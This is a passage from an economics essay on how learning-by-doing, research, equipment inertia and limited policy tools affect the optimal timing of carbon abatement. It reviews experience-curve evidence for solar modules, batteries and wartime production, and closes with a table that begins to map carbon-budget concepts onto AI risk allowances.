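Multiplicative learning saves most on expensive tonnes, and tonnes are expensive in years when the planner abates a lot. The planner therefore leaves more abatement to later years, when experience has lowered the whole cost curve. If costs fall linearly with cumulative abatement and halve by the end of the programme, the planner starts with about 14 percent less abatement than in the no-learning plan, whatever the interest rate. Seshadri notes that the multiplicative form is common in the literature. It is also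 the form that matches experience curves, which express learning as a percentage for each doubling of output.

Learning can make abatement grow faster even as the carbon tax rises more slowly. In Seshadri's model, the tax rises at the rate of interest without learning, and more slowly with either form of learning. With multiplicative learning, abatement becomes cheaper, so the same tax leads companies to abate more each year.

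Goulder and Mathai's simulations also used multiplicative learning, with knowledge dividing the cost of abatement, yet initial abatement usually rose, probably because they measured experience differently. Seshadri measures it by cumulative abatement, so a tonne counts the same whenever the planner abates it. In Goulder and Mathai's simulations, the knowledge gained in a year rises with the square root of that year's abatement, so four tonnes in one year yield only as much knowledge as one tonne in each of two years. Experience is therefore cheap to gain in the early years, when the planner abates little, and a large programme later could not easily replace it.

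It isn't clear which assumption is more realistic. A small pilot project can reveal many of the faults in a new design, which supports the square-root assumption. But Seshadri's version is closer to experience curves, which usually relate cost to cumulative output, regardless of how much was produced in any one year.

### The benchmark matters

*Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change* (Coppens, Dietz and Venmans, 2024) compares several kinds of technical progress within one analytical framework. It finds that, under a carbon budget, learning from cumulative abatement delays abatement compared with a world where technology never improves. It also finds that the delay is smaller than when the same kind of progress happens regardless of how much abatement is done, because the value of learning by doing "tempers the incentive to backload abatement".

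Their result depends on the planner having a fixed budget. If the planner instead weighs the cost of abatement against climate damage, learning-by-doing has an ambiguous effect on early abatement, as in Goulder and Mathai's formula. A planner with a fixed budget who abates more now must abate less later, but a planner without a fixed budget can respond to cheaper technology by choosing a stricter target, and so may abate more in every year.

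The value of practice can be large. In a numerical version without a fixed budget, Coppens and colleagues compared learning-by-doing with progress that arrives by itself. The cost of the last tonne abated at the start differed between the two cases by 73 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. Almost all of the difference came from the subsidy that companies receive under the best plan for the experience they create for others.

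The distinction between benchmarks helps explain the study that the IPCC cited as confirmation. *Endogenous Technological Change in Climate Change Modelling* (van der Zwaan, Gerlagh and colleagues, 2002), the published version of that study, uses a model of the world economy called DEMETER with two sources of energy, fossil and non-fossil. At the start, non-fossil energy supplies 4 percent of the total and costs 7.2 dollars per gigajoule, compared with 2.5 for fossil energy. Each doubling of cumulative non-fossil capacity initially lowers the cost of non-fossil energy by 20 percent, and that cost can eventually fall to half the long-run cost of fossil energy. Some customers buy non-fossil energy even while it is expensive, so its producers always have a small market in which to gain experience.

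They limited warming to 2°C and solved the model with and without learning, and with fixed and flexible demand for energy. Non-fossil energy supplied more than 20 percent of the total by 2030 with learning, but only a little over 10 percent without it. In the version with both learning and flexible demand, emissions peaked around 2030 at just under 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. In the other three versions, emissions rose above 10 billion tonnes and stayed above that level until about 2050.

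Van der Zwaan and colleagues concluded that learning justifies earlier abatement, and by more than previous studies had suggested. Grubler and Messner, for example, had found only a small difference. But some of the extra abatement comes from flexible demand, since people use less energy when it becomes more expensive. This kept emissions down even in the version of the model without learning.

The version "without learning" also includes a good deal of technical progress. The cost of non-fossil energy falls as it would under business as usual, from about 7 dollars per gigajoule in 2000 to about 3 in 2100, whatever the planner does. This free progress is a strong reason to wait. When learning replaces it, the planner has to install capacity to bring the cost down. The result therefore agrees with Coppens and colleagues that learning-by-doing favours earlier abatement than free progress does,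 but it doesn't show that learning-by-doing favours earlier abatement than unchanging technology would.

Reyer Gerlagh, who helped build DEMETER, later used a version extended to include carbon capture and storage. *The Value of ITC under Climate Stabilization* (2005) reports that the timing of emission cuts in this version depended relatively little on whether the model included learning, and more on the age structure of the equipment.

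### Models with little or no shift

Two other studies found that learning-by-doing hardly affects the timing of abatement or slightly delays it. One is *The impact of learning-by-doing on the timing and costs of CO2 abatement* (2004), by Alan Manne of Stanford University and Richard Richels, who also co-wrote the 1996 *Nature* paper. Schwoon and Tol report that, in this study, learning had essentially no effect on the best path of emissions but greatly reduced costs.

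In *Reducing CO2 Abatement Costs* (2002), an earlier presentation of the model, Manne and Richels assumed that costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of capacity. DEMETER has the same rate of learning, so that rate cannot explain the difference between the two models. But Manne and Richels limited how quickly new technologies could expand and old ones could shrink, which gave the planner less freedom to bring investment forward. They listed these limits first among the assumptions to test.

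They also gave learning a smaller role, letting only one carbon-free source of electricity and one other carbon-free source of energy become cheaper with experience. Most other technologies became 0.5 percent cheaper each year regardless of experience. The electricity source cost 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2000, and experience could lower this by 4 or 6 cents, depending on the scenario. In the more optimistic scenario, its cost could fall to 3.5 cents, below the 4.1 cents of a new American coal plant at 2000 costs. Companies would then eventually have a reason to build it even without a climate target, and a target adds less to learning if much of the learning would happen anyway.

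According to Schwoon and Tol, Rasmussen (2001) used a model of an economy with several sectors and found a slight delay in abatement. The learning function resembled Goulder and Mathai's, but only renewable energy became cheaper with practice, which probably explains the different result. The shadow-cost effect of cheaper future renewables makes all early abatement less urgent, including insulation and switching from coal to gas, but only abatement with renewables adds to experience. In Goulder and Mathai's model, all abatement adds to experience, which makes early abatement look more useful.

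Some of the disagreement could also come from the difficulty of solving these models. Experience makes a technology cheaper, which encourages more use and so more experience. A model may then have several plans that no small change can improve. For example, the world may build too few solar panels for solar power to become cheap under one plan, and enough under another. Manne and Barreto (2004), in *Learn-by-Doing and Carbon Dioxide Abatement*, warn that a standard solution method may stop at one of these plans even though a better one exists. Schwoon and Tol considered the problem negligible in their model because its technologies do not compete and the planner chooses only one path of abatement.

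Many of the models that governments now use leave out the value of practice. Coppens and colleagues reviewed 22 families of models and found that technical progress was exogenous in most of them. In some of the others, costs fell as companies installed more equipment, but the modellers ignored this benefit when they calculated the best policy. Such models account for the benefit of waiting for cheaper technology but not the benefit of practice, so the policies calculated from them will tend to include too little early abatement.

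### Which abatement to do first

Learning-by-doing can affect the choice of technology more than the total amount of early abatement. In *Allocation of pollution abatement under learning by doing*, Bramoullé and Olson (2005) studied a planner who can choose between technologies at different stages of development. The planner may do best to choose a new technology over a mature one that is cheaper today, because using the new one lowers its future cost. They also found that pollution taxes may have to differ between technologies to achieve this.

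In the versions of the DEMETER model with learning, the best policy in 2000 was a subsidy of about 30 percent on investment in non-fossil energy, with a carbon tax close to zero. The subsidy fell to a little over 5 percent by 2100. With flexible demand, the carbon tax rose to about 175 dollars per tonne of carbon by the same year, less than half its level without learning. The planner subsidised the abatement that built up experience early on, and at first did little to discourage other emissions. A country that followed this plan would install expensive solar panels in the first decade and might postpone replacing its old boilers, even if new boilers would cut emissions more cheaply.

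## How slow-changing equipment and limited policy tools alter the result

Goulder and Mathai's planner can raise abatement as fast as the plan requires and can pay for clean research directly. Real governments find both difficult. Cars and refrigerators last ten years or more, power stations 30 to 50, and many buildings longer, which makes rapid change expensive. A government that can tax emissions may still have no reliable way to support clean research separately from other research. Economists have added both difficulties to the models, which makes the contrast between research and practice much weaker.

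### The cost of changing quickly

The simplest way to model inertia is to add a cost that depends on how much abatement changes from one period to the next:

$$C^R(R_t)=m\,R_t^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad R_t=A_t-A_{t-1}$$

Here $R_t$ is the change in abatement and $m$ measures how costly change is. Because the change is squared, a sudden jump costs more than a gradual rise. Raising abatement by ten units in one period costs $100m$, while raising it by one unit in each of ten periods costs $10m$ in total.

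The no-learning plan starts low and ends high, so the planner has a long way to climb. Starting higher shortens the climb. If the planner can choose the starting level freely and pays only for later changes, the rule for the first period becomes

$$C_A(A_0)=\tau_0+\frac{2m\,R_1}{1+r}$$

The last term is the amount that abating one more tonne now saves on the cost of increasing abatement in the next period. The shadow cost $\tau_0$ is also higher than before, because the cost of change makes later abatement more expensive. Schwoon and Tol showed that both effects raise initial abatement when there is no learning.

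In the two-period example, with later costs weighted 0.25 and no inertia, the country abates 2 units now and 8 later. If moving from the first level to the second costs 0.625 times the square of the difference, paid in the second period, the cheapest plan becomes 3.5 units now and 6.5 later. If the country also has to pay for the initial rise from zero, it abates 2.33 units now, only slightly more than it would without inertia.

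Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, had introduced this kind of cost into the timing debate. They made the yearly cost of abatement proportional to

$$x^2+D^2A^2$$

where $x$ is the share of emissions abated and $A$ (in this formula only) is the yearly change in that share. $D$ is the time, in years, that the energy system typically takes to change. If $D$ is 50, raising the share by one percentage point in a year costs as much as keeping half of all emissions abated for that year. If $D$ is 20, it costs as much as keeping a fifth abated.

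They used a 20-year period to represent the turnover of appliances, cars and power stations, and found that this roughly reproduced the inertia in existing models. They considered 50 years more realistic because roads and cities last longer than machines, and new energy sources had historically taken about 50 years to grow from 1 percent to half of their eventual market.

The table shows their results at a discount rate of 3 percent. The cost of delay is the increase in total discounted cost if abatement starts in 2020 instead of 1997.

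| Ceiling | Abatement in 2020, $D=20$ | Abatement in 2020, $D=50$ | Cost of delay, $D=20$ | Cost of delay, $D=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm | 23% | 24% | 25% | 70% |
| 550 ppm | 5% | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| 450, 550 or 650 ppm, unknown until 2020 | 12% | 14% | not given | not given |

When the concentration ceiling is known, greater inertia raises abatement in 2020 by one or two percentage points, far less than changing the ceiling does. It affects the cost of delay much more, especially at 450 parts per million. The cheapest path reaches that ceiling in the 2050s, so a planner who waits until 2020 has to change the whole energy system in less time than it normally takes. The 450 ceiling matters more today than it did in 1997 because the concentration is now much closer to it.

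Uncertainty about the ceiling has a larger effect. When ceilings of 450, 550 and 650 are equally likely, the planner abates at least twice as much by 2020 as when the ceiling is known to be 550, their average. If the ceiling turns out to be 650, some of the early abatement was unnecessary, but wasting it costs less than the rush to cut emissions that a ceiling of 450 would otherwise require.

When the ceiling is known, the effect of inertia also depends on the cost formula. Ha-Duong and colleagues tried a version in which change costs extra only when it is faster than the natural replacement of equipment. With a ceiling of 550, abatement in 2020 was then 4 percent for either value of $D$, and with a ceiling of 450, more inertia lowered it slightly. But when the ceiling was uncertain, more inertia raised abatement in 2020 from 9 to 15 percent. Inertia is therefore a stronger reason for early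 abatement when the planner may have to speed up later.

### Inertia together with learning

Ha-Duong and colleagues did not model learning-by-doing but expected it to strengthen the case for early abatement. Schwoon and Tol tested this by adding the cost of change to Goulder and Mathai's model. They wrote its coefficient as the square of a timescale, as in $D^2$, which they set at 30 years. They lowered the ordinary cost of abatement to keep the total cost without induced progress the same. The cost of change then made up about a third of discounted costs over the first century.

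Adding inertia roughly halved the effect of research on initial abatement. Research still led the planner to start with less abatement, but inertia affected the starting level much more than research did. Research kept most of its effect only under a ceiling of 350 parts per million.

The change was greater with learning-by-doing, which no longer raised initial abatement in the central case. Abatement was almost identical with and without it until about 2025, after which learning-by-doing slightly lowered abatement. It lowered initial abatement as well when Schwoon and Tol reduced the discount rate to 2.5 percent, doubled the productivity of learning, or removed the progress that happens by itself. Under a ceiling of 450, it lowered initial abatement in every variant they tried.

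Inertia has this effect because it already makes the planner start with high abatement, which leaves less to gain from further practice, as with strict ceilings. In the two-period example, practice brings abatement forward only if the no-learning plan has more than twice as much abatement later as now. With inertia, that plan has 3.5 units now and 6.5 later, slightly less than twice as much, so practice lowers first-period abatement slightly, from 3.50 to 3.49.

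Inertia hardly changes the savings from learning, which depend mostly on better technology and very little on timing. In Schwoon and Tol's central case with inertia, practice lowered the total discounted cost of meeting the 550 ceiling by 32 percent, from about 400 billion dollars to 270 billion, compared with 35 percent without inertia. Research saved 20 percent, after counting the cost of the research itself.

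Part of the result follows from the model's assumption that learning lowers the ordinary cost of abatement but not the cost of change. If builders who had insulated a thousand houses could also insulate the next thousand faster, practice would lower both costs and probably affect timing more. Schwoon and Tol also let the planner choose the first level of abatement without any cost of change. They acknowledge that this overstates initial abatement, but they were more interested in how the path responds to learning than in the exact starting level. In runs without discounting, the planner still started higher to make the later climb smoother, so the free start does not explain the whole effect.

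They ranked the discount rate and the target first among the factors that determine timing, inertia second and learning-by-doing last. They concluded that anyone who already accepts substantial early abatement because of inertia should be cautious about using learning to argue for even more.

Later work supports treating the discount rate as one of the most important factors. In *Dynamic determinants of optimal global climate policy*, Grubb, Lange and colleagues (2023) weighed abatement costs against climate damage and derived a formula for the best initial spending. If there is no inertia and emissions would rise without abatement, the formula's largest term at low discount rates varies with the inverse sixth power of the rate, so halving the rate multiplies that term by 64.

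They also examined a carbon budget, with emissions starting at their actual level. Without inertia, emissions in the cheapest plan drop sharply at once, fall no further until mid-century, and then go steeply below zero after about 2085. With inertia, they fall in nearly a straight line. Inertia reduces abatement in the first years, because the immediate cut is no longer possible, and increases it in the following decades.

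Grubb and colleagues report that, under a carbon budget, the best initial effort, meaning spending, rises with the square of the system's transition time. In the version where this result is exact, all the costs are costs of change, and a longer transition time makes the same emissions path more expensive without changing the timing of the cuts. When the planner instead weighs costs against damage, more inertia slightly lowers initial spending.

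A single number for inertia also leaves out differences between kinds of equipment. In *Decision making under uncertainty and inertia constraints*, Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha-Duong found that differences in inertia between sectors were critical to how much each sector should abate, especially if action started 20 years late.

Campiglio, Dietz and Venmans (2026), in *Optimal climate policy as if the transition matters*, modelled closing dirty plants separately from building clean ones. Their data on companies and plants show that a small share of fossil equipment causes a very large share of emissions and can be retired cheaply. The best plan therefore halves emissions within ten years, even though change is costly. After that, the main limit is how fast clean energy can expand.

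In their model, the extra cost of expanding clean energy is proportional to $I^2/K$, where $I$ is investment and $K$ is the existing stock of clean equipment, so doubling the stock halves the extra cost of the same investment. This is a reason to start building early even if nobody learns anything from it. In cost data, this effect could easily look like learning-by-doing.

### When a carbon tax is the only tool

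In Goulder and Mathai's model, the carbon tax has to deal only with emissions, because other policies support research. Gerlagh and colleagues considered a government whose only climate policy tool is the carbon tax. It may subsidise research in general but cannot support clean research separately. They thought this was realistic because most national accounts do not record research as a separate activity, which makes it hard to direct support at particular companies.

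The length of patents then affects timing, because inventors need customers while their patents are still valid. Suppose an engineer could design a better wind turbine today, but power companies will not buy many turbines for another forty years. The patent will have expired by then and anyone will be free to copy the design, so the engineer has no financial reason to do the work now, however valuable the turbine will eventually be.

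In the model, a patent lasts one period, which is ten years in the simulations. Inventors can sell it for the profit it will earn in that period, so spending on research is a fixed share of the current value of abatement:

$$R_t=(1-\beta)\beta\gamma\,\tau_tA_t$$

In this equation, $R_t$ is research spending, $\tau_t$ is the carbon tax and $A_t$ is abatement. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe the market for abatement equipment. Research spending is zero when there is no abatement. With the values from the simulations, it is about 11 percent of the value of abatement, so abatement worth 100 million euros pays for about 11 million euros of research.

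A higher tax today therefore increases abatement, which increases research and lowers later costs. In the learning-by-doing model, a higher tax lowers later costs through abatement alone. Either way, the government should set the tax above the damage from pollution, because abatement also produces knowledge. Gerlagh and colleagues derived the ratio

$$\frac{\tau_t}{\theta_t}=1+b\,\frac{\eta_tH_t}{\theta_tA_t}$$

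where $\theta_t$ is the present value of the damage from one more tonne of emissions, $\eta_tH_t$ is the value of existing knowledge, and $b$ is a positive constant that differs between the two models. The ratio is highest when the clean industry is young, because most of the abatement that will use the knowledge is still to come. It falls as growth in the industry slows.

The two models give identical results if they have the same steady state and agree on three numbers:

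- the percentage by which abatement rises within a period when spending rises by 1 percent (about 0.9 in the simulations)
- the same percentage once knowledge has fully adjusted (1.2)
- the weight that the planner gives to the value of the next period's knowledge when valuing today's

For every research model of this kind, one can construct a learning-by-doing model in which any path of the tax produces the same abatement and the best tax is also the same. This equivalence depends on the government having only one tool. If the government can also subsidise equipment and clean research correctly, the best carbon tax in the research model equals the damage from pollution.

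Gerlagh and colleagues then simulated a shift from fossil to carbon-free energy, with carbon-free energy starting at 0.5 percent of fossil energy. When the tax was the only tool, it began at about twice the damage from pollution, and the ratio of tax to damage fell steadily over the next two centuries. The ratio followed a similar course when they doubled the length of the periods, which also doubled the life of patents.

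This ratio compares the tax with damage, whereas Goulder and Mathai's results compare abatement with and without induced progress. A high ratio does not necessarily mean more abatement. In the simulations, the tax was lower when the government had all the tools than when it had only the tax, yet carbon-free energy grew faster. Subsidies for research and equipment made abatement cheaper, so the government chose to do more of it.

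To isolate timing, Gerlagh and colleagues gave the government all the policy tools but required total discounted climate damage to be the same as under the tax alone. The government then did more research at the start and used slightly less carbon-free energy until about 2040, which agrees with Goulder and Mathai's result for research. But the difference was small, and all the paths with a climate policy were much closer to one another than to the path without one. In these simulations, as in Schwoon and Tol's, the source of learning affects timing but is not the largest influence on it.

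## What made clean energy cheaper

Solar modules and batteries have become far cheaper. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, put the cost of a module at 29.07 dollars per watt in 1980 and 1.08 dollars in 2012, both in 2015 dollars. Lithium-ion battery cells cost about 9,200 dollars per kilowatt-hour in 1991 and 78 dollars in 2024, according to IntelliNews (2026). Output of both grew greatly over the same years. If that growth caused the fall in cost, early buyers paid for a reduction that now benefits everyone, but they could have waited if costs would have fallen anyway.

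### The experience curve

An experience curve relates the cost of a unit to cumulative output, the number of units that an industry has ever made:

$$c=c_1Z^{-b}$$

Here $c_1$ is the cost of the first unit, $Z$ is cumulative output and $b$ measures how steeply cost falls. Doubling $Z$ multiplies the unit cost by $2^{-b}$, so the learning rate, or the fractional fall in cost per doubling, is $1-2^{-b}$. At a learning rate of 20 percent, $b$ is about 0.32, and the unit cost falls to 80 percent of its original level after one doubling, 64 percent after two and 51 percent after three.

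Cumulative production doubles quickly in a young industry. A company that has made a thousand panels doubles its total by making a thousand more, while one that has made a million has to make another million. The same subsidy therefore moves a new technology much further along its learning curve than an established one.

The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern in 1936, after noticing that aircraft took 20 percent less time to build with each doubling of output. *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (Grubb, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) reviewed more than 200 papers on energy innovation, 75 of which estimated experience curves. Its lead author, Michael Grubb, had objected in the 1990s to models with fixed rates of progress. The table gives typical learning rates from the review.

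| Technology | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Solar power, cost of capacity | about 20% |
| Onshore wind, cost of capacity | 5–15% |
| Offshore wind in Europe (one study, poor fit) | 5% |
| Electric vehicles and their batteries | mostly 9–16% |
| Household and consumer goods (15 technologies) | 18% on average |
| Nuclear power in many countries since the late 1960s | negative |

Small, modular products tend to have higher learning rates than large, complex plants. Nuclear power is the clearest exception to the pattern of costs falling with experience, because construction costs in the United States and France rose as experience accumulated. Costs in Japan and South Korea have been stable or fallen, so the technology alone cannot explain the increase.

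### Why the curve does not prove learning-by-doing

An experience curve shows that cost fell while cumulative output rose, but it would look much the same if practice had nothing to do with the fall. One reason is that falling costs raise demand, so the causation may run from cost to output. The other is that output in a growing industry often rises exponentially, which makes cumulative output rise exponentially too. On the logarithmic scale that analysts use, cumulative output then rises in a straight line over time, so a statistical test cannot distinguish its effect from that of time.

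Short-lived swings in output would help distinguish learning-by-doing from research-driven progress, but adding up past production smooths them out. Between 1942 and 1944, growth in the output of the US Army Air Forces' suppliers fluctuated by 4.7 percentage points from month to month, while growth in their cumulative output fluctuated by only about 0.6 points.

The economist William Nordhaus made this objection precise in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014). Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate the model in two equations:

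$$c_t=c_0\,Z_t^{-b}\,e^{-at}\qquad\qquad Q_t=D_0\,c_t^{-\epsilon}\,e^{dt}$$

In the first, cost falls with cumulative output and also at a rate $a$ per year through progress that would happen anyway. In the second, annual output $Q_t$ grows at a rate $d$ because demand is rising, and by a further $\epsilon$ percent for every 1 percent fall in cost. Once output is growing steadily, an analyst who plots cost against cumulative output will find a slope of

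$$\hat b=\frac{a+bd}{d+a\epsilon}$$

This equals the true $b$ if there is no outside progress. Otherwise it is normally too large, and it can be well above zero even when $b$ is zero.

In three hypothetical industries, demand would grow by 8 percent a year if prices stayed constant, and every 1 percent fall in cost raises sales by 1 percent. The industries differ only in why their costs fall.

| | Progress that would happen anyway | True learning rate | Observed fall in cost | Observed growth in output | Learning rate read off the curve |
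|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 3.8% a year | 0% | 3.8% a year | 11.8% a year | 20% |
| Time and practice | 2.0% a year | 10% | 3.8% a year | 11.8% a year | 20% |
| Practice only | 0% a year | 20% | 3.8% a year | 11.8% a year | 20% |

The three industries have identical records but need different policies. If a government paid to double cumulative output early, costs would not fall in the first industry, but they would fall by 10 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third.

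A statistical analysis can include a time trend to see how much is left for experience to explain, but the results are erratic when growth is exponential. In Nordhaus's data, adding a trend changed some estimates of $b$ more than tenfold, and many of the new estimates were implausible. Lafond and colleagues also cite a 2006 study of renewable energy by Papineau, in which including a trend sharply reduced the estimated effect of experience.

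### Separating practice from time

A better test needs output to change for reasons unrelated to cost. American production in the Second World War comes close, because the armed forces ordered what the fighting required. Orders also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so output did not grow exponentially. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Production had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car continued to fall. This is consistent with cost depending on accumulated experience rather than the current rate of production, although the passage of time could also explain it.

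Lafond and colleagues collected three sets of wartime data. The first has 152 monthly records of labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second gives the full cost of more than 500 military products at two dates each. The third contains price indices for War Department contracts. They estimated the effects of experience and a time trend together.

| Wartime data | Fall per doubling of experience, after allowing for time | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
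|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 14% | 33% |
| Full cost of products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

The labour estimate is the most stable of the three. It would have been 16 percent without the time trend, so adding the trend changed it little, unlike in Nordhaus's results. But labour is only part of cost, and factories installed more machinery during the war, which saved labour without saving as much money. Most of the records also come from the aircraft industry, which was improving unusually fast. The full-cost figures are much lower and are a better guide to what an early programme might save.

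The contract prices are the weakest evidence. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch of the War Department have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared from these data, though the margin of error was wide. They conclude that experience and time mattered about equally, with large differences between products. Their results also depend on their estimates of how much each factory had produced before the records begin. Under plausible assumptions, the time trend could account for as much as 70 percent of the fall.

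"Experience" in this study covers anything that grew with a product's output, including research. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending for each product, so they could not separate the effect of research from that of production itself. The factories also mostly built fixed designs in large numbers, whereas makers of solar panels and batteries keep changing their designs.

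*Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent test, using electric-vehicle batteries. It draws on sales of each electric model in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020 and records of who supplied each model's battery. Suppliers do not publish what each battery costs to make, so the researchers estimated these costs from vehicle prices, using a model of how carmakers set prices and bargain with suppliers.

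To isolate the effect of practice on costs, the researchers compared battery suppliers whose customers received different subsidies. Suppliers of batteries for cars sold in countries with generous subsidies gained experience faster, whether or not they were efficient. China created another difference between suppliers from 2016 to 2019, when it restricted its subsidies to cars with batteries from approved domestic companies. The favoured suppliers' costs fell faster than the others', even after allowing for progress across the whole industry, as we would expect if practice lowers costs.

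The current version of Barwick and colleagues' paper estimates that battery costs fell by 9.2 percent for each doubling of a supplier's experience, up from 7.5 percent in the January 2025 version. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a research brief from Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), attributes 42 percent of the fall in battery costs to learning-by-doing and 34 percent to industry-wide technical progress. The rest came from economies of scale, new battery chemistry and changes in the price of materials.

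Battery manufacturing is a clear example of learning-by-doing, because engineers have to tune hundreds of settings and tiny impurities can ruin a cell. At the plant that Tesla and Panasonic opened in Nevada in 2017, 80 to 90 percent of the early output was scrap, and it took years to cut this to 15 percent.

The 42 percent may understate what practice contributed, because it includes only what suppliers learned from their own production. If engineers in South Korea learned from batteries made in China, costs would fall across the industry, and the study would count this as industry-wide progress. Barwick and colleagues tried to measure learning across countries but could not distinguish it from the time trend, which is the same problem Nordhaus described. They estimated that, within a country, a supplier learned only 4.4 percent as much from a rival's production as from its own, but this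 figure is very uncertain.

### Separating practice from research and scale

A time trend does not show what happened in the laboratory. Kavlak and colleagues instead examined what had changed in a solar module. They wrote an equation for the cost per watt in terms of quantities such as module efficiency, the silicon in each wafer and factory size, and filled in the values for 1980, 2001 and 2012.

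Modules converted 8 percent of sunlight into electricity in 1980 and 15.2 percent in 2012. A module of the same size thus gave almost twice the power, which nearly halved every cost per watt, from glass to labour. But other things were changing at the same time, and their effects multiplied. Suppose that a module needs half as much silicon and silicon also halves in price. The silicon bill falls by three-quarters, and the method gives each change credit for half of that. On this basis, efficiency explains 23 percent of the fall in module costs from 1980 to 2012, cheaper materials other than silicon 21 percent, the silicon price 16 percent, lower use of silicon 14 percent, larger wafers and larger factories 11 percent each, and fewer rejects 7 percent. (A small residual item raised costs.)

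Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each change to a broader cause. They counted a change as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning-by-doing if it came in small steps from repeating routine manufacturing. Research accounted for 59 percent of the fall, economies of scale for 22 percent and learning-by-doing for 7 percent. The remaining 12 percent had other causes, mainly cheap silicon from the semiconductor industry.

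The 7 percent is the contribution of fewer rejects, which they credited entirely to practice. They acknowledge that practice may also have helped factories make larger wafers and waste less silicon. If practice accounted for all of both improvements, its share would rise to about a third. The low figure therefore depends a good deal on a judgement about what belongs in each category, which is much less certain than the equation for the cost of a module.

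The shares also weight the early years heavily, because they are measured in dollars. Module costs fell by 28 dollars per watt overall, and almost 25 dollars of that fall came by 2001. Experience curves depend on percentage changes, and in those terms the periods are more alike, with costs falling by 86 percent before 2001 and by 74 percent afterwards. Larger factories contributed only 8 percent of the fall in the first period. In the second, as the typical plant grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts a year, they contributed 36 percent, nearly as much as research.

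Market growth can also pay for research. Kavlak and colleagues assumed that companies did half of the research, roughly in line with their share of spending, and that they did it because government subsidies and quotas had created a market. Counting this research along with scale and learning-by-doing, they attributed about 60 percent of the fall in cost to policies that built the market. If private research had achieved nothing, which they thought unlikely, the figure would be about 30 percent.

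Patent records support the link between markets and research. According to Grubb and colleagues, most studies found that subsidies for solar and wind power led to more patents, although the results for wind were mixed. Dechezleprêtre and Glachant studied wind power in rich countries and found that every 100 megawatts installed was associated with about one extra patent at home and two abroad. The patents came after the installations, so they could not have caused them. But Nemet found no such link for the most valuable wind patents, which suggests that a growing market may encourage small improvements more than radical ones.

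Research and practice seem to have lowered battery costs separately. When Barwick and colleagues added each supplier's patents to their analysis, patents appeared to lower costs, but the estimated effect of practice hardly changed. Patents are an incomplete record of research, since companies keep some discoveries secret, but the result still makes it less likely that the 9.2 percent reflects research rather than practice.

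Grubb and colleagues conclude that causation runs mainly from large-scale deployment to lower costs, at least until a technology can compete without support. They excluded studies that dealt only with publicly funded research, and they did not try to compare its contribution with that of market demand, so their review does not show how a government should divide its money between research and subsidies.

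### How much to credit to each cause

The shares in the table do not measure quite the same things, because each study drew the boundaries between causes differently.

| | Practice | Research | Scale | Time and other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War production (Lafond and colleagues) | 40–67%, including research that grew with output | not separated | negligible | 33–60% |
| Solar modules, 1980–2012 (Kavlak and colleagues) | 7% | 59% | 22% | 12% |
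| Vehicle batteries, 2013–2020 (Stanford SCCEI) | 42% | mostly within industry-wide progress | part of the remaining 24% | 34% industry-wide progress, plus materials and chemistry |

Practice in the narrow sense was important for batteries and probably minor for solar modules. The difference may be partly real, since solar modules were much better in 2012 than in 1980 and most of that improvement needed new science. Part of the difference also comes from the studies' methods. Barwick and colleagues credit practice with anything that made a supplier cheaper as it gained experience, unless their other variables accounted for it. Kavlak and colleagues credit practice only with improvements they could trace to the factory floor.

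The results are more consistent if "practice" includes everything that depends on people buying the technology. Practice then explains about 60 percent of the fall in cost for solar, at least 42 percent for batteries and roughly half for war production. These figures rest on different assumptions, and the solar one could be much lower, but together they make it unlikely that costs would have fallen as far if everyone had waited. In Carbon Brief's *Why the low carbon transition may be much cheaper than models predict* (2021), Grubb and colleagues criticised models for implying that it is economically better to delay investment until research has lowered the cost.

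The need for a market is still a weaker argument for early abatement than it may seem. Economies of scale depend on the industry's current size, so a large programme in 2050 could achieve them too if companies could build the big factories in time. Companies may also do research for a market they expect later, as in Goulder's example of a carbon tax announced ten years ahead. Only accumulated experience requires earlier production, and it contributed the least of the three to making solar modules cheaper.

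The evidence also suggests that models with a learning rate of 20 percent, such as DEMETER and the model by Manne and Richels, overstate the benefit of practice if that rate comes from a simple experience curve. Over three doublings, a 20 percent rate lowers costs by 49 percent, while a 10 percent rate, close to the battery estimate, lowers them by 27 percent. An early programme would still reduce costs substantially, but by little more than half as much as those models assume.

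The strongest policy case is for supporting particular technologies while they are young. Learning from battery production made electric-vehicle subsidies more effective. According to estimates in Stanford SCCEI's brief, subsidies without learning would have raised electric-vehicle sales by 28 percent between 2013 and 2020, and learning without subsidies by 95 percent, but together they raised sales by 204 percent. Battery suppliers had too little reason to pay for this learning themselves. In simulations by Barwick and colleagues, the Chinese battery maker CATL kept only 22 percent of the gains from its own extra experience, and the rest went mostly to carmakers and their customers.

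The same case can't be made for nuclear power, whose record in the United States and France gives no assurance that building more will make it cheaper. Timing mattered even for batteries. China introduced its rule favouring domestic suppliers when they still had much to learn, and Barwick and colleagues estimate that introducing it five years later would have cost the country more than it gained.

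## From carbon to AI risk: which activity does the teaching

A risk allowance corresponds to a carbon budget, and the other main terms in the climate models also have counterparts in AI.

| Climate models | AI comparison |
|---|---|
| Emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide | Incurring a unit of catastrophic risk |
| Abatement | Avoiding risk, by giving up an activity or making it safer |
| Carbon budget | Risk allowance |
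| Cost of abatement | Benefits given up, plus the cost of safeguards |
| Shadow cost of emissions | Value of the later activity that one more unit of risk today rules out |
| No-learning plan | Best schedule if safety never improves |

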